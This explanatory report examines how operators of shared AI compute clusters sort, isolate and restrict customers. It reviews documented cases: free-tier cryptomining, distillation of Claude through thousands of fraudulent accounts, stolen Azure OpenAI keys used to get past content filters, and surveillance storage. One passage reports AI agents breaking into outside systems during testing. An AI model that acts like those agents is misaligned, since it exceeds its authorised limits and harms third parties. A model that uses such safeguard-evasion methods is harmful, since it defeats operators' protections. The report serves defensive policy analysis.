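# Separating customers by risk on shared AI compute clusters, and what it does about misuse

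## What is a shared AI cluster, and what does it mean to segment its customers by risk?

A shared AI cluster is a group of computers, built around the processors that AI models run on, that several customers use at the same time. Most of these processors are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first used to draw images but also suit the arithmetic of AI. Big cloud companies, specialised firms that rent out little besides GPUs, universities and public research centres all run such clusters. Whoever runs a cluster is its operator, and a customer whose work runs on equipment that other customers also use is a tenant.

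Risk segmentation means that the operator of a shared cluster sorts customers, or their intended uses, into tiers according to the harm they might do, and gives each tier its own level of access, separation and monitoring. Banks have long done something similar with their account holders. How much segmentation achieves on a cluster depends on what a customer has rented and whom the operator is trying to protect.

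### The equipment

*Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* describes a reference design from the chip maker NVIDIA, built from servers with eight GPUs each. Seventy-two servers make a unit, and the largest system that NVIDIA lists as fully tested has 16 units, or 9,216 GPUs. A network that carries up to 800 gigabits per second in each direction links the servers. It has to be fast because training a large model spreads one calculation over many GPUs, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. Storage traffic and the operator's management commands travel separately.

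Users normally reach the cluster indirectly. In the arrangement that NVIDIA describes for clusters running Slurm, a common scheduling program, they sign in to a login node, an ordinary computer without GPUs. There they submit a job, which consists of a program and a request for a number of GPUs. The scheduler queues the job and assigns it to servers when enough of them are free. The job reads its data from storage that every server can reach, and writes back checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. A head node collects telemetry, the routine measurements the operator uses to monitor each machine.

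Users of a cluster share an entry point, a queue, storage, a network, and sometimes the chip itself. Whether that is a problem depends on who they are. NVIDIA states that its design supports several teams but does not currently support multitenancy. Teams in one company answer to the same owner, while tenants may be strangers or competitors. Research groups on a university cluster fall somewhere between the two. Google Cloud uses "tenant" more loosely in its guide to shared clusters, where it includes a company's own teams.

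### Why operators put strangers on the same machines

Idle GPUs are expensive, so operators have a reason to share a cluster among customers. Nebius, a specialised GPU provider, set its price for one B300, a recent NVIDIA chip, at $9.50 an hour from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that rate, an eight-GPU server that stands empty for a day costs its operator about $1,800 in lost rent. Customers have a reason to share as well. The upfront cost of a large data centre is so high that AI developers often rent, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

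An operator that runs models for its customers can waste capacity even with every machine switched on, because each model needs GPUs that hold it in memory and most models get few requests. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Aegaeon* that 94.1% of 779 models at Alibaba Cloud received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *C2CServe* that the median active model in a three-week record from Alibaba was idle for 96% of the hours observed. The models were busy at different times, though, so their combined demand was much smoother than demand for any one model, which is the reason to pool GPUs across them.

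How tightly can an operator pack them? Xiang and colleagues give a formula. If requests for each of *M* models arrive at random at a rate λ, and each takes *T* seconds to answer, then the expected number of models with work in hand at any moment is

*M* × (1 − e^(−λ*T*)).

If each model receives a request about every 27 seconds and takes about 17 seconds to answer it, nearly half the models are busy at any instant. An operator that swaps models only between requests can therefore fit fewer than three on each GPU. One system that swaps models in the middle of an answer can fit up to seven. In a trial deployment, it cut the GPUs needed for a few dozen models from 1,192 to 213. But this sharing also means that one GPU may work for several customers within a few seconds, which a customer worried about attacks from others on the same hardware would want to avoid.

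Dividing a cluster into compartments has the opposite effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DeepShare*, spent a week measuring a university cluster of 219 GPUs that its managers had split into 12 "virtual clusters" with fixed monthly quotas. Average use of the GPUs' computing capacity was 19.8%, yet short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, longer than they typically took to run. The queue was part of the problem, since it served jobs strictly in order of arrival, and a week at one university is a small sample. Still, an operator that gave each risk tier its own fixed block of GPUs would be dividing its cluster in the same way, and should expect some of the same idleness. Idle time also saves little money. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) reports that on a platform of more than 10,000 GPUs, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level while GPU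 power stayed at 80%.

### Two ways to buy, and who controls the software

In raw compute rental, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service, the customer decides what runs on the machines. Under the usual definition, from the US standards agency NIST, the customer can run arbitrary software, including the operating system (Mell and Grance, 2011, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*). The operator controls the underlying infrastructure and little else. A customer can download a model, retrain it and run it with no filter on its inputs or outputs.

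In a managed model service, the operator runs the model, and the customer sends it requests and gets answers. The operator chooses which models to offer and can put its own software between the customer and the model. Microsoft, for example, builds systems into its managed services that screen for harmful requests and outputs, and tells customers who build their own applications that those applications need a safety system too.

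Whose software handles a request before the model does is a more useful test for telling the two apart than the industry's labels. Microsoft calls its Azure OpenAI Service "platform as a service", whereas Heim and colleagues class access to ready-made models as "software as a service" (and leave it out of their proposals). Some cases are also mixed. A customer may upload a model it has retrained and have the operator run it, so that the operator controls the serving software but the customer controls what the model has learned.

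In Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the provider typically secures the place where the model runs and supplies the platform's safety controls, while the customer is responsible for how its people use the system, including what they type and which rules they must follow. This division is reasonable when an honest customer has careless staff, but it leaves a dishonest customer to oversee its own misuse.

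### Three dangers

Discussions of "security" on shared clusters often run together three things that differ in who acts and who gets hurt.

One tenant may attack another. Google Cloud warns that standard GPUs do not automatically clear their memory between workloads. If a drug company's job finishes and a stranger's job starts on the same chip, the stranger may be able to read what the company left in memory, unless the operator restarts the virtual machine in between. SecurityWeek has reported a more serious flaw in NVIDIA software that could have let a customer take control of a whole server and reach the data and models of everyone else on it.

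A tenant may also use its own share of the cluster to harm people outside it, without affecting other tenants. Suppose a tenant rents eight GPUs, installs a model that anyone can download, trains it to stop refusing harmful requests, and uses it to write thousands of scam emails to pensioners. The tenant pays on time, and nobody else on the cluster notices anything.

Someone may also take over an honest tenant's account. Suppose a university lab posts code online, forgetting that it contains the key to the lab's cloud account. A stranger copies the key and starts twenty servers over a weekend. The stranger might attack other tenants, harm outsiders, or simply use the servers at the lab's expense. The operator's records would show a customer with a good reputation using more computing than usual.

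Google Cloud's guide advises operators to isolate tenants so that "a compromised or malicious tenant" can do less damage to the cluster and to other tenants. This covers both hijacked and dishonest customers, but it leaves out the people outside the cluster whom they might harm. Although that omission is reasonable in a page about isolation, an operator or regulator would be wrong to assume that criminals cannot use a well-isolated cluster.

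### Three acts

Risk segmentation is really three separate acts, and an operator can perform any of them without the others.

Sorting means finding out who a customer is and what it intends, and assigning it to a tier on that basis. The usual tool is know-your-customer checks like those that banks carry out. The community cloud that Mell and Grance describe is a crude form of sorting, because it serves only organisations with shared concerns, such as common security requirements. A research centre that admits only academics sorts in much the same way. In a public cloud, sorting conflicts with self-service. Mell and Grance say an essential characteristic of cloud computing is that customers can obtain machines without human contact at the provider, and any tier that requires someone to read an application gives up part of that.

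Separating customers means isolating them with technical barriers that stop one from reading, altering or slowing another's work. These barriers range from software controls inside a shared server to giving a customer the whole machine.

Restricting means limiting what a tenant may use, regardless of how it treats other tenants. An operator can cap the number of GPUs, withhold its most powerful chips, or reserve certain models and features for customers it has approved.

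| | A tenant attacks another tenant | A tenant harms outsiders with its own allotment | Someone takes over an honest tenant's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting customers | Some help: the operator can keep doubtful customers off machines that hold sensitive work | Some help: it turns a few away and puts a name to the rest | Little: the thief inherits the victim's tier |
| Separating their work | The main defence | None | Keeps the thief away from other tenants, but not from the victim's own data |
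| Restricting what each may use | Little | The main defence | Caps what the thief can do, at whatever the victim's tier allows |

The more access an operator gives its trusted tier, the more useful a trusted customer's password is to a thief. The account of a lab that has passed every check and can use thousands of GPUs is a better target than a new account limited to eight. Besides deciding who belongs in each tier, operators therefore need some protection against account takeover, such as stronger sign-in for customers with higher limits.

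Sorting customers by risk does little on its own. If an operator knows exactly who its customers are but gives them all the same machines on the same terms, its customer list may deter some people and will help investigators afterwards. But the list doesn't stop anyone who isn't deterred until the operator uses it to refuse or limit them.

Heim and colleagues, writing about regulation, make a similar division. They propose four roles for companies that supply computing power: securing systems, keeping records, verifying customers and their activities, and enforcing rules by limiting access. Securing corresponds roughly to separation (though it also covers physical security and protection against model theft), verifying to sorting, and enforcing to restriction. Record keeping supports the other roles and lets investigators trace an incident to a real person or company. The proposal concerns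 the few customers who use enough computing power to build or run the most advanced systems, and the scammer with eight GPUs would use far less than that.

The empty cell in the middle of the table is central to the rest of the subject. **Isolation alone protects other customers, but it does not stop a customer from misusing what it has rented.** Even perfect barriers between customers would not stop the scam emails, which leave through the internet connection that came with the machines. If the operator moved the scammer to a server with no other customers, the pensioners would receive the same emails.

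The one apparent exception is a set of network rules, described in Google Cloud's guide, that control which addresses a tenant's programs may contact. An operator that uses these rules to keep tenants from reaching each other is isolating the tenants. Using them to cut a tenant off from the internet may well prevent harm to outsiders, but that is restriction, because it takes away something the tenant would otherwise have. It would be hard to impose on everyone, since most customers need to fetch data and models from elsewhere, and many rent GPUs to serve the public. The operator therefore has to decide whose connection to limit, and for that it needs some way of telling customers apart.

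## What misuse by cloud customers has been documented?

To separate risky customers from safe ones, an operator needs some idea of what risky customers look like, but operators rarely publish this. In a handful of cases, an operator, a prosecutor or an outside investigator has given enough detail to establish who the customer was, what it rented or stole, and how the misuse was detected. The customers included people using invented identities and a government ministry. Some harmed outsiders, while others mainly took computing power without paying for it.

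### Free accounts and invented customers

Cryptocurrency miners run repetitive calculations, and the currency's network pays them in new coins. Their main costs are machines and electricity, so they keep everything they earn if a cloud company covers those costs. This made free trial accounts an obvious target.

GitLab, which hosts software projects, gives its users some free time on shared machines that build and test their code, and cryptocurrency miners have exploited it. GitLab's *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS* (2021) describes a sharp rise in abuse that raised costs, intermittently slowed the service for honest users and kept staff working around the clock. From 17 May 2021, GitLab required new free users to provide a valid credit card before using the shared machines. The company admitted that the measure was imperfect, and by the next quarter mining on its free tier was rising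 again. In *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*, a proposal to GitLab's engineers, staff credited the card rule with some success and asked to store a little non-identifying data about each card so that they could see which abusive accounts had used the same one.

The card rule was a small risk tier, in which users without a card lost access to the shared machines. Anyone with a supply of cards could get past it, and one group apparently had one. Morin (2022), of the security firm Sysdig, described a mining operation, which Sysdig named PurpleUrchin, that ran on free accounts at GitHub, where programmers store and test code, at Heroku, which runs customers' applications, and at several other services. In *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 130,000 accounts the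 group had opened, 100,723 of them on Heroku. At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Because some accounts had unpaid balances, the researchers concluded that the group had used fake or stolen cards.

One of the largest unpaid balances the researchers found was $190. They suspected that others were much larger, but if most were about that size, no single account would have been worth a few hours of an investigator's time. The operators had already put these accounts in their lowest tier, with the smallest allowances, and the group got round these limits by opening more accounts.

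In 2022 Heroku announced that it would start to withdraw its free plans on 28 November because its teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of them. The announcement listed paid plans for running a program from $7 a month. Heroku planned a separate programme for students and nonprofit organisations, so some honest users of the free plans would have to apply for access that had been open to anyone. PurpleUrchin's activity on GitHub also peaked that November. Unit 42 draws no connection between the two, and the group was already using GitHub in October, so the timing may be a coincidence.

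According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, Charles Parks, of Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two well-known cloud providers between January and August 2021. He paid for none of it and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He registered accounts under various names and through companies he ran, including one called MultiMillionaire LLC. He falsely told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once.

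The providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and mounting unpaid balances, and he deflected their questions. Meanwhile, they approved him for higher levels of service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) alleges that he also persuaded the providers to defer his bills. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

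The providers in effect already had a risk tier, and Parks reached a higher one by lying. They seem to have relied on his own account of his business, and asking for evidence of the students might have exposed the lie. Requiring payment in advance would have worked better still. Parks used computing worth at least three and a half times what he earned from it, so his scheme was profitable only if somebody else paid. But a customer who wants computing to defraud pensioners may be willing to pay for it, and then there are no unpaid bills to alert the provider.

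### False accounts used to copy a model

The same method works on a managed model service, where the attacker wants the model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to produce cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects that competitors did this with Claude, against its terms of service. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

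Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The laboratories therefore used resellers, which ran large networks of false accounts both on Anthropic's own service and on cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic banned one account, the reseller replaced it with another. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

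Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts comes to about 670 per account. Usage probably varied widely between accounts, but a busy programmer could easily send 670 requests for legitimate reasons. Individual requests were not very suspicious either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is harmless unless variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

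These are the accusations of a competitor, made from records that only it and its partners hold. At publication, according to TechInformed, none of the three laboratories had responded publicly. There is some support from elsewhere: Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. (OpenAI is of course a competitor too.)

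It is debatable whether this counts as misuse in the same sense as fraud against pensioners. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the accusation raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The direct loser is Anthropic, which argues that there is also a wider harm because models built this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons, for example. This prediction is plausible, but Anthropic published no measurements of the resulting models alongside it.

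In response, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated accounts and shared technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people most often exploited those routes to set up false accounts.

Tighter verification does not appear to have ended the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. That is more than the three earlier campaigns combined. Alibaba had no comment. Tom's Hardware (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic sent its letter to the two leading members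 of the Senate Banking Committee shortly before a hearing on AI, and asked for penalties on firms that distil models in this way. Anthropic therefore had an interest in reporting a large number, but it also had some reason to be careful, because it gave lawmakers a specific figure in writing.

If the Alibaba campaign ran for the full three months, each account averaged about 13 exchanges a day. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop many ordinary users. Anthropic already applied the strictest possible tier to customers in China by refusing them. That failed because the customers hid who they were, and finer tiers would have failed for the same reason without better identity checks or a way to link accounts.

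### Stolen keys

A thief can use a real customer's account instead of creating a false one, and may need only the customer's API key, a long string of characters that the customer's program sends with each request.

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models for paying customers, to generate images that its rules prohibit. The owners of the keys included several US companies. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported that Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on 19 December. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, names four of the defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of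 celebrities who had not consented to them. Microsoft also alleges that some of the defendants had tools that worked with other companies' AI services.

The people who made the images were mostly customers of the people who had the keys. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into those who wrote the software, those who supplied it to others, and those who used it. The suppliers often offered different levels of service at different prices. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers described a supplier with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft reproduced the email but did not vouch for the number.

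Microsoft says in its public statement that members of the group got the keys by collecting credentials that customers had exposed in public places. In its complaint, however, it says it does not know precisely how the defendants obtained all the keys, and it mentions evidence that at least one defendant had been active on a website for trading stolen data.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Members then began to blame one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft made the allegations in a civil suit, and no court had tried them at that stage.

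Microsoft already gated access to the Azure OpenAI Service. It describes the service as having "Limited Access", which means that customers must meet eligibility criteria and be approved before they can use it. The owners of the stolen keys had been approved, and the thieves gained access by using their keys. A stricter test for customers would have helped only by reducing the number of keys available to steal.

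The group would have met weaker filters and left Microsoft much less to examine if it had stolen the key of a customer with two exemptions that Microsoft grants. Microsoft normally stores requests and outputs for up to 30 days and checks them for breaches of its terms, a practice known as abuse monitoring. Customers who handle sensitive data and seem unlikely to misuse the service can apply to have this turned off, and Microsoft then keeps none of their requests. Some customers can also get approval to loosen the content filters. Microsoft may be right to trust these customers, but its approval doesn't account for a thief who has their key.

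A tier that restricted how trusted customers sign in, without changing what they may do, might have changed the outcome. Microsoft advises customers with live applications to move from keys to its stronger sign-in system, or failing that to replace their keys regularly, but keys remain the default for most Azure services. If Microsoft had required the stronger system from every customer with access to image generation, a key left in published code would have been much less useful to whoever found it.

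### Customers the operator knew

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Human Rights Watch (2025) identifies the customer as Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, and credits the investigation jointly to the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Microsoft, whose standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

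Smith writes that the review behind this decision covered only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

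Records like these can show an operator which services a customer buys, how much of them it uses, and where, but not what it stores. A large archive of satellite pictures might produce much the same bill as a large archive of phone calls, and only people who knew what the unit was doing could tell Microsoft which it was. Smith thanks the Guardian and notes that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its commitments to customers' privacy. An operator that keeps such commitments may therefore need outsiders to report some kinds of misuse, however good its own records are.

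Microsoft's decision seems to have moved the work elsewhere more than stopped it. According to sources in an extract of the Guardian's later report, reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the calls had been stored in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, and Unit 8200 appeared to have moved them out of the country within days of the original story. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment. Human Rights Watch called Microsoft's action "an important first step".

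Verifying this customer's identity would not have helped, because Microsoft already knew who it was. A tier that took account of intended use might have done more. If an intelligence agency asks for bulk storage and AI services together, an operator could require a written statement of purpose before agreeing and a right to audit afterwards. The operator would have to be willing to lose the contract, perhaps to a less demanding competitor. Storm-2139 could be treated as a crime, but this was a dispute with a government over what that government may do, and operators will be slower to act in such disputes.

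A known tenant can also cause harm without meaning to. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into the systems of outside organisations during testing. Neither company intended this. An operator that rents machines to a laboratory for such tests probably trusts it more than most tenants. Any scheme that sorts customers by honesty or competence would put the laboratory in the top tier, with the largest allowance of GPUs and perhaps the least scrutiny. The danger came from the particular job, so the useful measure would be to restrict that job, for example by cutting off its internet access by default. The operator would have to know that the job was a test of hacking ability, and the easiest way would be for the laboratory to tell it.

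### How the cases compare

| Case | Known customer or impostor? | Scale of use | Who found it? | Would a stricter tier have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurpleUrchin mining, 2022 | Impostors with over 130,000 accounts | Tiny per account, large in total | Outside researchers published it; Heroku was already fighting abuse of its free plans | Only by closing the free tier to everyone |
| Parks's mining, 2021 | A real person with a false purpose | Large: over $3.5 million in eight months | The providers asked questions; prosecutors established the fraud | Yes, if the providers had checked his story or taken payment first |
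| Copying Claude, 2026 | Impostors, through resellers | About 670 exchanges per account in the first three campaigns, over 16 million in all | The operator, with some help from other companies | Little, without better identity checks or links between accounts |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Thieves with real customers' keys | Small: thousands of images | The operator | No, but stronger sign-in might have |
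| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Known customer | Large storage; AI use undisclosed | Journalists | Perhaps, with conditions on use |

Identity checks look most useful against Parks, PurpleUrchin and the laboratories that copied Claude, all of whom lied about themselves. The checks would have had to go beyond a name and a card number, since PurpleUrchin seems to have had cards and Parks had registered companies. Even a perfect check at sign-up would not have helped against Storm-2139 or the Israeli unit.

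The amount of computing was a poor guide to the harm. Generating thousands of images is a trivial load for Azure, and the copying of Claude was spread across so many accounts that each looked ordinary. Rules aimed only at the largest users, like those that Heim and colleagues propose, would have missed most, and possibly all, of these cases. Such rules address a different danger, and an operator worried about ordinary misuse cannot rely on the amount of computing alone.

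The evidence that exposed misuse depended on the product. Microsoft and Anthropic run the models their customers use, so they could look at requests, and they found the misuse themselves. The providers that rented machines to Parks apparently saw strange usage and unpaid bills. Microsoft had the Israeli unit's bills and consumption records but did not open a review until a newspaper explained what they might mean.

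Disclosed cases are a biased sample, because someone has to notice the misuse and then want the public to know about it. Microsoft published the Storm-2139 case partly to deter others, and Anthropic made its disclosure while arguing for controls on chip exports to China. Prosecutors announce the people they charge, but operators that close suspicious accounts seldom issue a statement. The sample probably overrepresents customers who did not pay and customers who used services where the operator could read their requests.

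The documented cases include no customer who rented and paid for GPUs, installed their own model and used it to harm people outside the cluster. This may be because such customers are rare, or because operators that rent out bare machines see too little of what happens on them to catch such customers often.

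## What can an operator see of a customer's work?

An operator that rents out bare machines knows who pays for them, which machines they are, how long they run and how heavily they are used. It usually does not know what the customer's programs are for. The scammer with eight GPUs is a good test of how much the operator can learn from the information it has, because the scammer pays on time, runs a downloaded model and does nothing that would look odd on an invoice.

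Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the privacy policies of a sample of large and small providers, to find out what information operators already collect. They order this information from customer details up to the customer's own code and data. The table adapts their list and adds managed model services.

| What the operator might see | Raw compute rental | Managed model service | Can a customer falsify it? |
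|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: names, cards, sign-in addresses | Yes | Yes | Much of it, easily |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for each customer | The operator counts requests instead | Hardly at all |
| Telemetry: power, memory use, how busy each chip is | Partly, depending on how the operator rents out the machine | Yes, but it covers many customers at once | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
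| Network traffic: amounts, times and addresses | Yes | Only the customer's connection to the service | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Requests and outputs | No | Yes, where the operator's agreements allow it | The customer can lie about the purpose, but the text is there to read |

An operator that rents out raw compute can measure the machines closely but cannot read customers' work. If it runs a managed model service instead, it can read the work, and measuring the machines would add little because customers share the GPUs.

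### Identity and billing

Operators collect names, billing addresses, card details and tax identifiers, and often the device, time zone and internet address customers sign in from. Customers can invent much of this, as the mining group with 130,000 accounts did. The details are more useful in combination. If a company claims to sell dental software in Ohio but its staff sign in only at night, Ohio time, the operator has a reason to look more closely, though the company may employ people abroad.

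Billing records are much harder to fake because the operator makes them itself, counting machines and hours in order to charge for them. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter. The records contain nothing about the content of the customer's work, which is why Microsoft could learn only a limited amount from them in its 2025 review of an Israeli military customer. But they do show the maximum amount of computing a customer could have done, which is valuable information about training runs.

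### Estimating a training run from the bill

The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An operator can estimate this as

number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU × seconds of use × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a GPU's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

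Suppose a customer rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly that of NVIDIA's widely used H100, and the operator assumes 40% utilisation. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the estimate is

1,000 × 10^15 × (2.6 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Our customer has bought about a tenth of that, so reaching the threshold would take ten times as many GPUs for the same month, or the same GPUs for about 290 days. The Commission also presumes that a model counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP (Mondaq, *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*), which the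 customer's GPUs would perform in about three days.

Crossing either threshold is legal. The Act's duties fall on the developer, who must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify it. An operator's estimate could therefore help show that a customer should have notified the Commission.

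Even with a poor estimate of utilisation, the operator can tell that the customer did not cross the higher threshold on this rental alone, because these machines would perform only 2.6 × 10^24 operations at an unrealistic 100%. Heim and colleagues point out that such a total is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided its month among dozens of small experiments.

The peak speed is uncertain too. A GPU typically performs about twice as many operations a second if each number uses half as many bits, and the operator cannot tell from a bill which number format the customer chose. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second each, the same machines would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so the example implies a peak speed nearer 6 × 10^14. An error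 of that size would matter for a customer just below a threshold, but hardly for one at a tenth of it.

A bigger gap is that the operator can't see compute it didn't sell. The Act counts a model's cumulative compute, and part of that may have come from another company's machines. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers include a method for estimating compute from the hardware, and Mondaq notes that developers may instead estimate it from the model's architecture. An operator can use only the hardware method, because it knows neither the model's size nor how much data the customer trained it on.

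At the same speed and utilisation, the scammer's eight GPUs would take about a century to reach 10^25 FLOP. The scammer doesn't need that much compute, because somebody else has already trained the model.

### Telemetry and network traffic

Telemetry lets the operator replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Operators already record power consumption and traffic between servers to keep their clusters healthy. They can also take more detailed readings inside each server, such as how busy a GPU's cores are and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. Heim and colleagues found that some operators already collect these readings and that the tools to do so are available to the rest.

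How an operator rents out a machine also affects what it can read. If it divides a server into virtual machines, its own software runs underneath the customer's and may have access to the chip's internal counters. If the customer takes the whole machine and installs its own operating system, the operator may be limited to what it can measure from outside, mainly power and network traffic. Power is a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work a chip does.

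An operator can work out from the traffic between servers which of them are cooperating on a job, even without knowing what the job is. Traffic in and out of the cluster is easy to record because operators meter it and sometimes charge for it. A large training run usually exchanges little data with the outside world while it is under way, whereas a chatbot on the same machines would exchange small messages with the public all day.

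In raw compute rental, network records are the best evidence an operator has of a customer's purpose, because they include the addresses the customer's servers contact. If the scammer's servers contacted thousands of mail servers a day, the operator could notice without reading any emails. But a firm that sends newsletters would make the same connections.

### Requests and outputs

In a managed model service, the operator can read the emails themselves, subject to its promises to customers about storing requests. Microsoft and Anthropic used this access to find misuse on their services. The text can still be ambiguous. A message telling a pensioner that her bank account is frozen might come from a scammer, or from a bank preparing a fraud-awareness course for its customers.

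In raw compute rental, the same text sits on a machine that the customer controls. According to Heim and colleagues, operators do not look at customers' code and data without permission, except when they must to keep the cluster running or comply with the law. The barrier is therefore partly the operator's promise not to look, and an operator that keeps this promise cannot check which data went into a model or which safety tests the developer ran. Confidential computing may eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

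### Checking what a customer declares

An operator that cannot read a customer's work can still try to infer what type of computation it is, which is called workload classification. Heim and colleagues describe how this might work for the largest customers.

The operator first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train one of the most advanced models at a reasonable cost and speed. The list may be short, because operators tend to specialise, and the operator can ignore customers who rent anything smaller. It then runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records the telemetry. It uses these records to set thresholds for each type of job, or to train a program to recognise each type.

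When a customer asks for one of the listed configurations, the operator verifies the customer's identity and asks it to declare what the machines are for. Automated checks compare the declaration with the telemetry. If the two don't match, or if the result is inconclusive, an employee of the operator follows up.

Suppose a customer declares that it will run a public chatbot and rents 20,000 GPUs. If the GPUs then work at a constant rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in a regular pattern and hardly contact the internet, they are probably training a model. The operator would want to look at several signals together because power use alone can mislead. It can stay high all night on machines serving few requests.

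The declaration is useful even if the checks are imperfect, because a customer who answers falsely has broken a promise. The operator can suspend it for this reason, whatever it was really doing, but could not do so if it had never asked.

Heim and colleagues expect automated checks to make more mistakes on real customers' jobs than in tests. In one test they cite, a program was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten designs an AI job used, based on telemetry from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT cluster. Researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

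### Recognising training from the outside

Several researchers have since tested the narrower question of whether a GPU is training a model or doing something else. Training ought to be recognisable because it takes more computation than inference, which is running a finished model to get answers. Inference passes text forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its errors, and then an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much as reading it.

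Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, all of which NVIDIA's GPUs supply without slowing the job down. They ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining (their summary table lists 16 others). With repeats on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's large B200, they made 1,404 runs.

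They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each half-minute of telemetry as training or not. On runs held back for testing, it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

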